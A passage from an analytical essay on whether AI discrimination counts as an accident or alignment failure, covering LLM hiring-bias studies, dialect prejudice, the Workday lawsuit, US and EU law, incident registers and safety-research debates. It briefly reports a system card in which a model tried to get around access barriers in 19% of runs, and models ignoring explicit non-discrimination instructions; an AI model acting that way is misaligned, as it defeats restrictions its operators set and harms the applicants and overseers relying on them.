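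Gao and colleagues think developers first overcorrected for the prejudice in their data and then got better at achieving neutrality. This is plausible, but their study included only one model from 2023, and Claude 2.0, from the same year, already favoured women. Gao and colleagues also required one-word answers and switched off the hidden reasoning of the GPT-5 models. GPT-5.4-mini may not do as well with a longer, more realistic prompt, since earlier models failed on prompts of that kind.

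Other studies show that the direction of bias depends on the task. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, yet recommended lower pay for them than for men with the same CV. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. It also describes a test in which software that retrieves CVs by similarity to a job description favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the wording of the task and the job description may determine which sex a model prefers.

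The 2024 finding of dialect prejudice has held up better than its exact figures. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found the same prejudice, and found that it was stronger when a model compared two texts directly, as a recruiter might ask it to do with job applications. Naming the dialect also made the bias worse, which contradicts the earlier finding that models are more careful when race is mentioned explicitly. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the method to judgements about housing and to two Nigerian varieties of English. They found that models penalised varieties both for their association with Black speakers and for their low prestige.

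A model can therefore favour an applicant who has a Black-sounding name but mark down another for using language that sounds Black. An employer who tested only names would miss the bias against language.

The developers' own reports don't settle how the newest models behave. The bias section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, covers political even-handedness, elections and a standard set of questions about stereotypes. In one question, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old are at a book club, and the model must say who was forgetful. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Mythos 5.1 answered every question of this kind correctly, and its few errors on the others showed almost no bias towards stereotypes. That is a good result, but these questions test for open stereotypes, which earlier models had already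 learned to avoid, and none of the three tests has the model choose whom to interview.

### Which differences to forbid

One of the four instructions that Karvonen and Marks used bans discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups, and tells the model to "engage in neither form". If a model given this instruction still favors Tamika Williams over Todd Baker, it hasn't followed the instruction. The conflict between definitions of fairness that made COMPAS so hard to judge doesn't arise here, because the two candidates have the same CV, so differences between the groups' average qualifications are irrelevant.

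Developers already treat comparable failures as safety problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether the model respects warnings and access restrictions at work, and reports the failures under alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. In one test, the model tried to get around a barrier in 19% of runs. An instruction not to discriminate is also a restriction, so if ignoring a login page is an alignment failure, ignoring a ban on racial preference should be one too.

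People still disagree about what the ban should cover. Gao and colleagues think a preference in either direction fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. Supporters of affirmative action could reply that a small preference for applicants whom human employers call back less often makes the overall result fairer. Tamkin and colleagues declined to take sides and offered their prompts as a way for companies and governments to set the level of preference themselves. That is reasonable for a research paper, but a company that sells a model to employers has to choose a level before releasing it.

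People who agree on equal treatment still have to decide which traits may affect a decision. Some models in Arcuschin and colleagues' study approved more loans when the application was in formal language. Formal writing may matter for a job as an editor, but it is weak evidence of whether someone will repay a loan, and a preference for it could disadvantage speakers of African American English. The researchers use "bias" to mean only a systematic shift in decisions and leave others to judge whether a given shift is wrong. A specification that only forbids discrimination doesn't settle which shifts are wrong either.

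### The four tests

These cases pass the intention test, since the developers trained their models against prejudice and there is no evidence that any of them wanted these gaps. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the preference for women and non-white people may come from raters' views, or from training against racism and sexism that generalised too far. But Anthropic has known since 2023 that its models can discriminate in such decisions, so it should anticipate gaps in newer models even if it doesn't intend them.

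The hiring results pass the departure test more clearly than any earlier case, because the models did not follow an explicit instruction. It is less clear whether the dialect results pass. GPT-2's designers trained it only to predict text, and if people on the web write prejudiced things about speakers of a dialect, a model that reproduces the prejudice predicts well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed further from their designers' aims, because human feedback was supposed to make them less prejudiced.

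Under the fault test, the lack of dialect examples in the feedback data is a good candidate for a fault in the learning process. For hiring, the editing experiment shows that the models' representations of race and sex affect their decisions, but it does not show which part of the training caused this. Employers may share the blame. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2023 that the company did not permit automated decisions in the high-risk uses they had studied, which included job offers.

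The remedy test gives different results for the applicants and the defendants. If an edit or better training made a model treat identical CVs identically, it would remove most of the wrong to the applicants. But if a model sentenced speakers of both dialects to death equally often based on a tweet, every death sentence would still be unjust, even though the model no longer discriminated between them.

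## How laws, incident registers and safety bodies classify discrimination

An employer who screens applicants with a language model can be liable for discrimination in the United States and the European Union even if neither the employer nor the model's developer intended it. Intent matters more to some organisations that record AI incidents. Some safety bodies that once counted discrimination among their concerns now leave it out or give it less attention.

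### Unintended discrimination in law

The European counterpart of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule or practice is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Other directives use similar wording for sex and, in employment, for age, religion, disability and sexual orientation. None of these directives requires a claimant to prove intent.

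Both doctrines cover foreseen as well as accidental discrimination. A bank that foresaw a disparity and went ahead is as liable as one that never checked. Neither doctrine requires a design fault, so a bank with accurate data and a sensible objective could also be liable if it can't justify the disparity.

A design fault can still help a claimant. The Race Equality Directive covers health care, so a European hospital that ranked patients by predicted cost might have to show that predicting cost was necessary. That would be hard to show, because Obermeyer and colleagues found that a different label identified more of the sickest patients.

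### The federal retreat

Disparate impact is still part of US law because Congress wrote it into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, and a president can't repeal a statute. But federal agencies can decline to enforce it. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact when they enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Guidance the EEOC had cited on how to assess the adverse impact of hiring software is no longer available. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, and the health department did the same in a 2026 rule.

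Under the order, federal enforcement now depends on intent. Agencies can still sue over a deliberate age limit like the one iTutorGroup allegedly used, but they would not sue over software that unintentionally turned away just as many older people.

Private claimants can still use the disparate impact doctrine. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes a "fractured legal landscape" and reports that AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, is defending the doctrine in a case against Workday.

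### The Workday case

Workday sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, alleging that its software screens people out by race, age and disability. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), he claims that Workday acted as the employers' agent, not that it was his prospective employer. If that argument succeeds, a software vendor could be liable for a disparity that neither it nor its customers intended.

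Judge Rita Lin allowed the claims to proceed in July 2024, and in May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. In her order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she noted that Mobley had already stated a plausible age claim "on a disparate impact theory". She later rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants, HR Dive reported. In June 2026 she ruled that the company must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

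More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse permission for wider group claims about race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each employer decides whether to switch on the disputed features and whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

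People joined the case because employers had turned them down, which weakens one of Workday's arguments. The company points out that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But if employers with the feature rejected 95% of applicants over 40 and employers without it rejected 80%, every rejected applicant would still report a rejection. To detect the difference, an expert would need the ages and results of everyone who applied, including those who got the job.

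Workday says that the data the claimants have obtained don't include ages, and that their expert did not analyse age. This is a serious problem for the claimants because, although they don't have to prove intent, they do have to prove a disparity and connect it to the software.

### Colorado drops its duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies using AI for important decisions to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Companies would have had to look for discrimination before anyone sued, but the law never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI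 Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, doesn't define algorithmic discrimination. It covers software that has more than a minimal influence on decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits. Companies must tell people that they use such software and, if a decision goes against someone, explain within 30 days what part the software played. The person can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

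These rights are useful when a company has made a mistake about one person, such as recording the wrong date of birth. They help much less with a disparity, because a company can refuse too many women without getting any facts about them wrong. The law also gives no one the right to correct a prediction or score, so a patient whom the health-care algorithm ranked too low would have found accurate data in her file and had no right to correct her score.

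Many of the systems in the earlier cases would fall outside the new duties. The law excludes advertising, so it would not cover Facebook's delivery of job notices. Criminal courts aren't on its list of covered areas, and most health providers and health insurers are exempt except when they act as employers. The law does cover hiring with a language model. It might have covered iTutorGroup's age limit, but only if the tutors would have been employees rather than contractors.

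Whether an accidental disparity is unlawful in Colorado therefore depends on the state's older discrimination laws, which remain in force. The new law requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the company using the software according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if that company used the product in a way the developer had intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. In Danks and London's example of the self-driving car trained in America and shipped to Britain, who made the mistake similarly depends on the maker's plans.

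Intent is relevant again when the state enforces the new duties. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be corrected, but need not do so for knowing or repeated violations. The attorney general's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise is not binding and leaves the key terms undefined.

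California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day and refer more directly to discrimination. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that businesses must generally let people opt out of such decisions or appeal to a human. An employer is exempt if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would do the job and the software does this "without unlawfully discriminating".

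### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats some discrimination as a reportable incident. It regulates a list of "high-risk" uses that includes screening job applicants and, unlike Colorado's law, targeting job advertisements. Companies that provide AI systems for these uses must report any "serious incident" to national authorities. The term covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, including the duty not to discriminate.

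The Act's definition of an incident does not require intent. But a disparity is an incident only if it breaks the law, so a company must work out whether it can justify the disparity before it knows whether it must report it. Companies must normally report within 15 days of learning of an incident. This deadline suits events with a date and a place, such as chemical leaks, but a company that never adds up its hiring results by group may never learn of a disparity.

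The duty will probably have little effect before December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as hiring, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Only high-risk systems can have a reportable serious incident, so postponing the rules that decide which systems are high-risk also postpones the reporting. In the meantime, European discrimination law applies to the same software.

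### How registers record intent

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a similar definition in 2024. It counts an event as an AI incident if the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to certain harms, including human rights violations and breaches of laws that protect workers. Because the definition covers use as well as malfunction, it would include the iTutorGroup case even if the software rejected older people as instructed. The OECD can therefore count discrimination as an incident without deciding whether it was an accident.

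The AI Incident Database also accepts both deliberate and accidental harm, but some of its classification schemes record which it was. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, designed two of these schemes. In the first, the person classifying an incident chooses between "accident", "deliberate or expected" and "unclear". The "deliberate or expected" category covers both harm that somebody intended and harm that somebody only foresaw, so it would include an employer who ignored a warning that its software would reject more women as well as one who wanted that result.

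The database's entry on the health-care algorithm is hard to classify. "Accident" or "unclear" fits better than "expected", because there is no evidence that the developers wanted to exclude Black patients, and nobody has shown that they expected the algorithm to do so. A strict classifier could argue that they should have expected this result because it was foreseeable, but "expected" should mean that they did expect it.

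In CSET's second scheme, classifiers record whether somebody designed the system to do harm. Far fewer cases meet that test. Facebook's delivery system would count as unintentional both before and after the company learned of the skew, because Facebook built it to sell advertising. Under the first scheme, the same skew could change from an accident to an expected harm once researchers published their results. Classifiers using the two schemes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a company that knowingly tolerates a disparity.

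The AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2024, covers descriptions of risks from published lists rather than events. It classifies each risk by cause, and puts unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups in the same broad category as toxic content. It records intent separately, so a discrimination risk can be intentional, unintentional or, if the original list didn't specify, neither.

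The repository defines an intentional risk as an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and an unintentional one as an unexpected outcome. These definitions depend more on foresight than on intent. They resemble the second definition of an accident in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which depends on whether the harm was unexpected. By this standard, the disparity in COMPAS was probably unintentional when Northpointe designed the score. It would be intentional in a similar score that a court adopted after the impossibility proofs, even if the court regretted the disparity. Anyone who counts the "unintentional" entries in a register needs to check which meaning its compilers used.

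### Discrimination as an accident in 2021

CSET also published one of the clearest statements that discrimination can be an AI accident. In the policy brief *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) wrote that accidents were already making headlines, citing false arrests caused by inaccurate face recognition and "unexpected racial and gender discrimination by machine learning software". They classified authoritarian governments deliberately using algorithms to discriminate by race or ideology as misuse rather than an accident.

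"AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat" divides accidents into failures of robustness, specification and assurance. In a robustness failure, unfamiliar inputs cause a system to malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what "the designer or operator intended". In an assurance failure, people can't adequately monitor or control the system.

Arnold and Toner describe a hypothetical robustness failure that is also a case of discrimination. Millions of Americans use a phone app that checks photographs of their skin for cancer. Its developers trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe, so it misses many cancers on dark skin. A few years later, researchers find thousands of extra late-stage diagnoses among Black patients, and hundreds of people have died. In another hypothetical robustness failure, a missile-defence system mistakes glare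 on the horizon for an attack. Arnold and Toner attribute both failures to distributional shift. They treat the racial pattern in the first as a consequence of that shift, not as a reason to classify the failure differently.

The reference to an operator is a useful change from the 2016 definition. If the careers website that advertised on Facebook counts as an operator, the skewed delivery of its ad was a specification failure, regardless of what Facebook intended.

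Arnold and Toner are also more willing to call a foreseen failure an accident. They observe that before some technological accidents, "known risks are brushed aside, or obvious fixes go unmade". Their examples of accidents that look preventable in hindsight include the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Chernobyl meltdown. People ordinarily call these accidents, though managers had received warnings. This seems to count against the view that discrimination by an AI system stops being an accident once the system's owner knows about the disparity.

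But the cases differ in what the people in charge knew. The managers who launched Challenger took a risk that the shuttle would fail, but would have stopped the launch if they had known it would. After 2019, Facebook had evidence that the skew was already happening and kept the system running. An accident can result from ignoring a risk, but harm that people knowingly allow to continue is much harder to call an accident.

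### Safety bodies since 2025

The first International AI Safety Report, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, partly agreed with CSET. It divided the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and placed bias among the malfunctions, alongside unreliability and loss of control. "Malfunction" is a good description of a face-analysis program that fails on a third of darker-skinned women, but it fits the COMPAS dispute poorly because most of the gap in false positives would appear in a score that worked as intended.

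The 2026 edition kept the same three groups but dropped the separate section on bias, so its malfunctions are now reliability and loss of control. It focuses on risks that emerge as AI becomes more capable. A similar interest in future systems may have kept fairness out of the 2016 agenda. Neither choice of scope implies that biased software is working properly.

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The institute's original plan in 2023 had included harms to society. The change set the institute's priorities, but the government did not argue that bias is a different kind of failure.

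Many leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes capable of something dangerous. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that these frameworks mostly cover mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no threshold for discrimination. It names NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a compulsory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

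The frameworks' structure partly explains the omission. A typical framework requires stronger safeguards once a model passes a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a weapon. Discrimination has no such threshold, since a simple scoring formula can discriminate as badly as the most advanced language model. Developers also test for bias outside these frameworks, as Anthropic does in its system cards, but a poor result doesn't usually trigger a framework's safeguards. Cohere's approach shows that a company can choose to include everyday harm.

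### Eight papers out of 2,182

Silva and Oduro also measured how rarely safety researchers write about race. They collected 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model classified 2,182 of them as safety and 4,226 as ethics, based on their titles and abstracts. Only 8 of the safety papers mentioned race, 6 of them in passing, and none named Black communities. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, slightly more than ethics.

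The count of 8 is less striking given how the two researchers defined safety. They assigned studies of social bias in language models to ethics unless a paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem in advanced models. As they acknowledge, this makes their finding that race research belongs to ethics "partly true by construction". They chose this rule to find out where such research falls under AI companies' definition of safety.

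Some of the measures were designed not to depend on which category a paper was in. One of them, how often safety papers mention race, still partly depends on it, because the definition had already moved many of the relevant papers out of safety. A more convincing measure is how papers in either category describe racial harm. Of the 254 that focused on race, only 3 used the language of safety. Some of the others studied safety methods, such as filters for toxic language that harm speakers of African American English. Researchers described even these cases as problems of bias, though it would seem to be an obvious accident when a filter built to prevent harm ends up harming one group.

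The sample leaves out journals, so it misses Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health-care algorithm and Hofmann and colleagues' study of dialect. It also misses papers that discuss race only in the main text. The comparison of research methods depends less on how often abstracts mention race, but it still depends on how the model sorted the papers.

| Method or evidence | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
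|---|---|---|
| Audits of systems | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Systems in real use | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Data from participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Internal workings of models | 2.2% | 37.6% |
| Automated metrics | 68.5% | 93.8% |

Obermeyer and colleagues found the health-care disparity by examining software in use at a hospital, and Buolamwini and Gebru audited products on sale. Safety researchers who seldom do either are unlikely to find such failures, however they define an accident.

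Silva and Oduro think the omission has deeper causes. They argue that the field distinguishes catastrophe from bias by who is harmed, not by how severe the harm is, and they trace this to ideas about human worth that justified slavery and colonialism. Their counts of abstracts fit that explanation but can't establish it, because they don't show why researchers chose their subjects. A preoccupation with catastrophe doesn't fully explain the neglect of race either, since by their figures only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

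AI safety and AI ethics researchers also tend to work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same field. More than 85% of the connections between the two fields came from just 5% of papers. When the 400 best-connected authors were removed from the network, the share of links within a field rose to 90.7%.

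Two disagreements may keep the fields apart. Some ethics researchers think that work on human extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers think that demands for justice are too vague to build into a model. Neither disagreement is about whether anyone intended the harm.

The separation may be less complete than the 83.1% suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. A single paper was enough to put someone in this mixed group, so many of its members may have done little work outside their main field. Even so, the overlap fits Amodei's view in 2016 that researchers specialise without thinking the other field's problems unimportant.

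## Specification failure or political harm: the arguments tested on the cases

The table applies the four tests to the six cases. iTutorGroup and the Dutch tax authority have separate rows because their results differ.

| Case | Was the harm unintended? | Did the system depart from what its designers wanted? | Was there a fault in the objective, data or learning process? | Would correcting the fault remove the wrong? |
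|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care algorithm | Yes, at least until October 2019 | Probably, if they wanted to find the sickest patients; no, if they wanted to predict cost | Yes, the label | Partly, because health systems would still spend less on Black patients |
| Face analysis | Yes, though partly foreseeable | Probably | Yes, in the data or the objective | Yes for unlocking a phone, no for unjust surveillance |
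| COMPAS (racial gap in false positives) | Yes, but predictable after 2016 | No by the maker's standard of fairness, yes by ProPublica's | Mostly no | No |
| Job advertisements | Yes, but Facebook knew by 2019 | Yes for the advertiser, no for Facebook | Perhaps in the predictions; in the auction, only an omission | Only if more women see the advertisement |
| iTutorGroup (as alleged) | No | No | No | Deleting the age limit would, for future applicants |
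| Dutch childcare benefits | No for the extra checks on foreigners; yes, at first, for the ruin of families | Mostly no | Yes, but rules outside the model did much of the harm | No |
| Language models in hiring | Yes | Yes | Probably, in the training | Mostly |

Only iTutorGroup fails the intention test outright. In the other cases, nobody has shown that anyone wanted the worst of the harm. But in several of them, researchers, reporters or lawyers told the people in charge what was happening, and any harm after that is much harder to call unintended.

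The argument that discrimination is a specification failure requires a "yes" in the second column, which is the hardest to fill in. For the health-care algorithm, COMPAS, the job advertisements and the Dutch benefits, the answer depends on whose aim counts. Hiring with language models comes closest to a case where everyone in charge asked for the same thing and didn't get it.

### Discrimination as a failure of alignment

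People who take this view usually treat discrimination as part of value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) made the case to a wide audience. Its opening pages discuss COMPAS and software that had learned sexist word associations alongside a system that was supposed to win a boat race.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) also describes the boat race. A system trained to get a high score in the computer game CoastRunners steered its boat in circles, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race. The health-care algorithm failed in a similar way. A high score usually indicates good racing, and high medical bills usually indicate sickness, but in both cases the measure failed to match what it stood for.

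The comparison works less well when we ask whose wishes the system failed to meet. Gabriel and Ghazavi quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the purpose we put into a machine had better be "the purpose which we really desire". In the boat race, "we" are the researchers, the only people with a stake in the result, but in a hospital "we" could be the software company, the insurer, the doctors or the patients, who may want different things.

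Gabriel and Ghazavi address this problem by widening the idea of alignment. Researchers usually try to align a system with one person's instructions, intentions or preferences, but all of these can be "misinformed, irrational, or unethical", so a system can be perfectly aligned with its owner and still do wrong. Gabriel and Ghazavi call unfair systems cases of "social value misalignment", meaning that the systems don't do what society wants. They also give examples from before AI, such as Interstate 20, a motorway that Atlanta's planners deliberately routed as a boundary between Black and white neighbourhoods. The road worked as the planners intended, so there was no specification failure, but it was misaligned with any decent idea of what a road is for.

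Social value misalignment covers every case in the table, including iTutorGroup, but it is so broad that it no longer separates accidents from anything else. A company that programs an age limit on purpose and a company that picks a bad label by mistake have both built misaligned systems. The concept also assumes that society wants something definite, which wasn't true in the case of COMPAS. Gabriel and Ghazavi acknowledge that reasonable people hold different moral views. They say alignment therefore has a political side, and the people a system affects should be able to endorse its principles. In saying so, they concede a good deal to those who call discrimination a political harm.

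A better defence of the narrower claim, that discrimination is often an ordinary specification failure, is its practical results. A new label removed most of the bias from the health-care software, and editing language models removed most of their hiring gaps. Even Narayanan (2025), a severe critic of fairness research, writes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that companies and governments have generally been willing to fix a biased algorithm where it really was the problem. He mentions Amazon, which scrapped its recruiting tool, and British police, who changed a risk score that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods.

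He counts only a few of these cases, however, and they may not be typical. Errors are easiest to repair when they also hurt the system's owner. Amazon gained nothing by marking down good female engineers, so it had no reason to defend the tool.

Different people work on fairness and alignment, which is odd if the two are one problem. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) explains the division historically. In its account, AI safety formed around the risk of extinction, fairness research around inequality, and a third field, which studies robots and other machines that work with people, around accidents in the sense of physical mishaps. Each field then developed mathematics for its own danger. This supports the view that the fields divided for historical reasons, but a shared form of error doesn't make the choice of objective any less political.

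### A safety problem that need not be an accident

Discrimination can be a safety problem whether or not it is an accident. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025) defines AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On this definition, work on bias belongs to AI safety because bias is a harm, whether a designer made a mistake or an employer chose an age limit.

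Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their definition with two narrower ones, one that limits AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems and one that treats it as a branch of engineering. They object that the first separates problems that have the same cause. A language model that writes hate speech and one that explains how to make a bomb have both learned from text that contained such things, so it makes little sense for two fields to study them. The engineering definition leaves out theoretical work that everyone already counts as AI safety, such as arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power. They conclude that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

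Their argument that the broad definition would also reduce harm is weaker than it looks. They imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions, and ask which would prevent the most harm. The community with the broad definition does best because they stipulate that it ranks projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent. A real field could adopt the broad definition and keep funding the same projects. Still, they have a fair answer to the fear that work on bias would draw money away from work on catastrophes, because this community would put work on catastrophes first if it prevented more harm.

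Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety excludes questions about power and legitimacy because these aren't mainly about reducing harm. They add that safety research normally assumes that a given outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it. Both assumptions hold for a face-analysis program that fails on a third of darker-skinned women. But in the COMPAS dispute, people disagreed about which outcome was the harm, so much of it would fall outside AI safety even on the most generous definition of the field.

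### Bias-fixing as a diversion

Other writers think the search for faults is itself harmful. In a 2018 essay, *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Powles and Nissenbaum complain that researchers have become obsessed with competing mathematical definitions of fairness, and that deference to technologists has narrowed the thinking of lawyers, ethicists and journalists. They argue that bias is a social problem, so treating it as a computational one hides its causes. According to cApStAn's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues*, a summary of the essay, they would rather ask which systems deserve to exist and who decides, and they want the public to be able to stop a system that harms society too much.

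Narayanan develops this argument by imagining that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. The courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on a prediction, and there are serious objections to that unrelated to race. He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extreme risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. If they are right, the dispute over error rates was about how to distribute detentions that mostly should not have happened.

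Narayanan makes a similar point about hiring. One program that scored applicants on video rated the same person much higher when reporters digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A program that scored people at random would pass most tests for group bias, but it would still be an insult to everyone who had to perform for it. Narayanan also notes that employers use such tools mostly for low-paid jobs, a kind of inequality that no audit of a single program can detect.

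Narayanan's purest example of a political question is Amazon's choice in 2016 of which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in the neighbourhoods it chose. Amazon said it had considered cost and efficiency. If so, the system probably did what the company wanted, with accurate data. Narayanan thinks the result was unjust, but he doesn't think scholars can calculate how much of the country's past injustice a retailer must put right. He thinks that should be decided through democratic politics.

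The claim that small repairs get in the way of larger reforms is harder to support. Narayanan himself says it is difficult to test, and the history of face recognition offers little evidence for it. Microsoft improved its product after the Gender Shades audit of 2018, and San Francisco banned police use of the technology the following year. Attention to bias doesn't seem to have kept people there from asking whether the police should have the technology at all, and it may have encouraged them. But it could be discouraging such questions in hiring, where Narayanan observes that vendors advertise their bias audits but have never let outsiders check whether the products predict job performance.

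### "Unintended" as an excuse

Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, criticize the word "unintended" itself. In their story, a composite of several real conversations, a "smart cities" enthusiast wants a central system to clear the streets for ambulances. His companion points out that the system would allow mass surveillance, and that the patient would still wait for hours at the hospital. He answers, "There are always unintended consequences", and considers the matter closed.

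Parvin and Pollock trace the phrase "unintended consequences" to the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1936 about "unanticipated" consequences. Later writers replaced his word with "unintended", which hid the harms that people foresee but don't want. Merton also explained why people fail to anticipate harm. They may be ignorant or mistaken, or so intent on an immediate result that they consider nothing else. The last explanation fits the Dutch officials who expected enforcement to pay for itself well.

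The two definitions of an accident in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" differ in this way, since one uses the word "unintended" and the other "unexpected". A company that wants to sound innocent will prefer the first, because after reading the audit it can still call the harm unintended but can no longer call it unexpected. Parvin and Pollock also describe the "angel trick", in which people excuse themselves by claiming responsibility for only a small area. Everyone involved in Facebook's auction could do this with some truth. The homeware shop could say that it only wanted customers, the careers website that it only bought views, and Facebook that its delivery software only looked for cheap clicks.

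The best reply is that a word's misuse is a reason to use it precisely. Intention still matters for blame, and in some American legal claims it decides whether the victim wins. A register can keep Merton's distinction by recording intention and foresight separately. Calling something an accident can also lead to an investigation, as it does when an aeroplane crashes, rather than end the conversation as it does in Parvin and Pollock's story.

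### When perfect prediction counts as fair

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, make the political argument formally. They start with a decision-maker who says yes or no to each person, for example an employer who hires or rejects. Let $W$ be 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let $M$ be the person's "merit", which here means only whatever the decision-maker cares about, and let $c$ be the cost of saying yes. The decision-maker tries to maximise the average of

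$$W\,(M-c)$$

Now suppose $M$ is 1 for someone who would do the job well and 0 for someone who wouldn't, and $c$ lies between 0 and 1. If software predicts $M$ perfectly, the employer hires exactly the people who would do the job well.

One common standard of fairness, predictive parity, requires the people chosen from each group $A$ to have the same average merit:

$$E[M \mid W=1, A=a] = E[M \mid W=1] \quad\text{for every group } a$$

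Everyone the employer hires has a merit of 1, so the average is 1 in every group, which meets the standard. The employer also makes no errors, so error rates are equal. Northpointe and ProPublica would both have had to call such a system fair, regardless of the employer's aim or how unequal the result was.

Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of two groups. Because of worse schools, only 60 in group A would do the job well, compared with 80 in group B. The employer hires anyone whose chance of success is above 50%. At first it knows only which group each applicant belongs to, so it hires all 200. This violates predictive parity, because 60% of the people hired from group A succeed, but 80% of those hired from group B do. Then the employer buys software that predicts perfectly who will succeed. It now hires 60 people from group A and 80 from group B, all of whom succeed, so the system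 is fair by this measure. But 60 people who would have been hired before are now rejected, and 40 of them are from the group with the worse schools.

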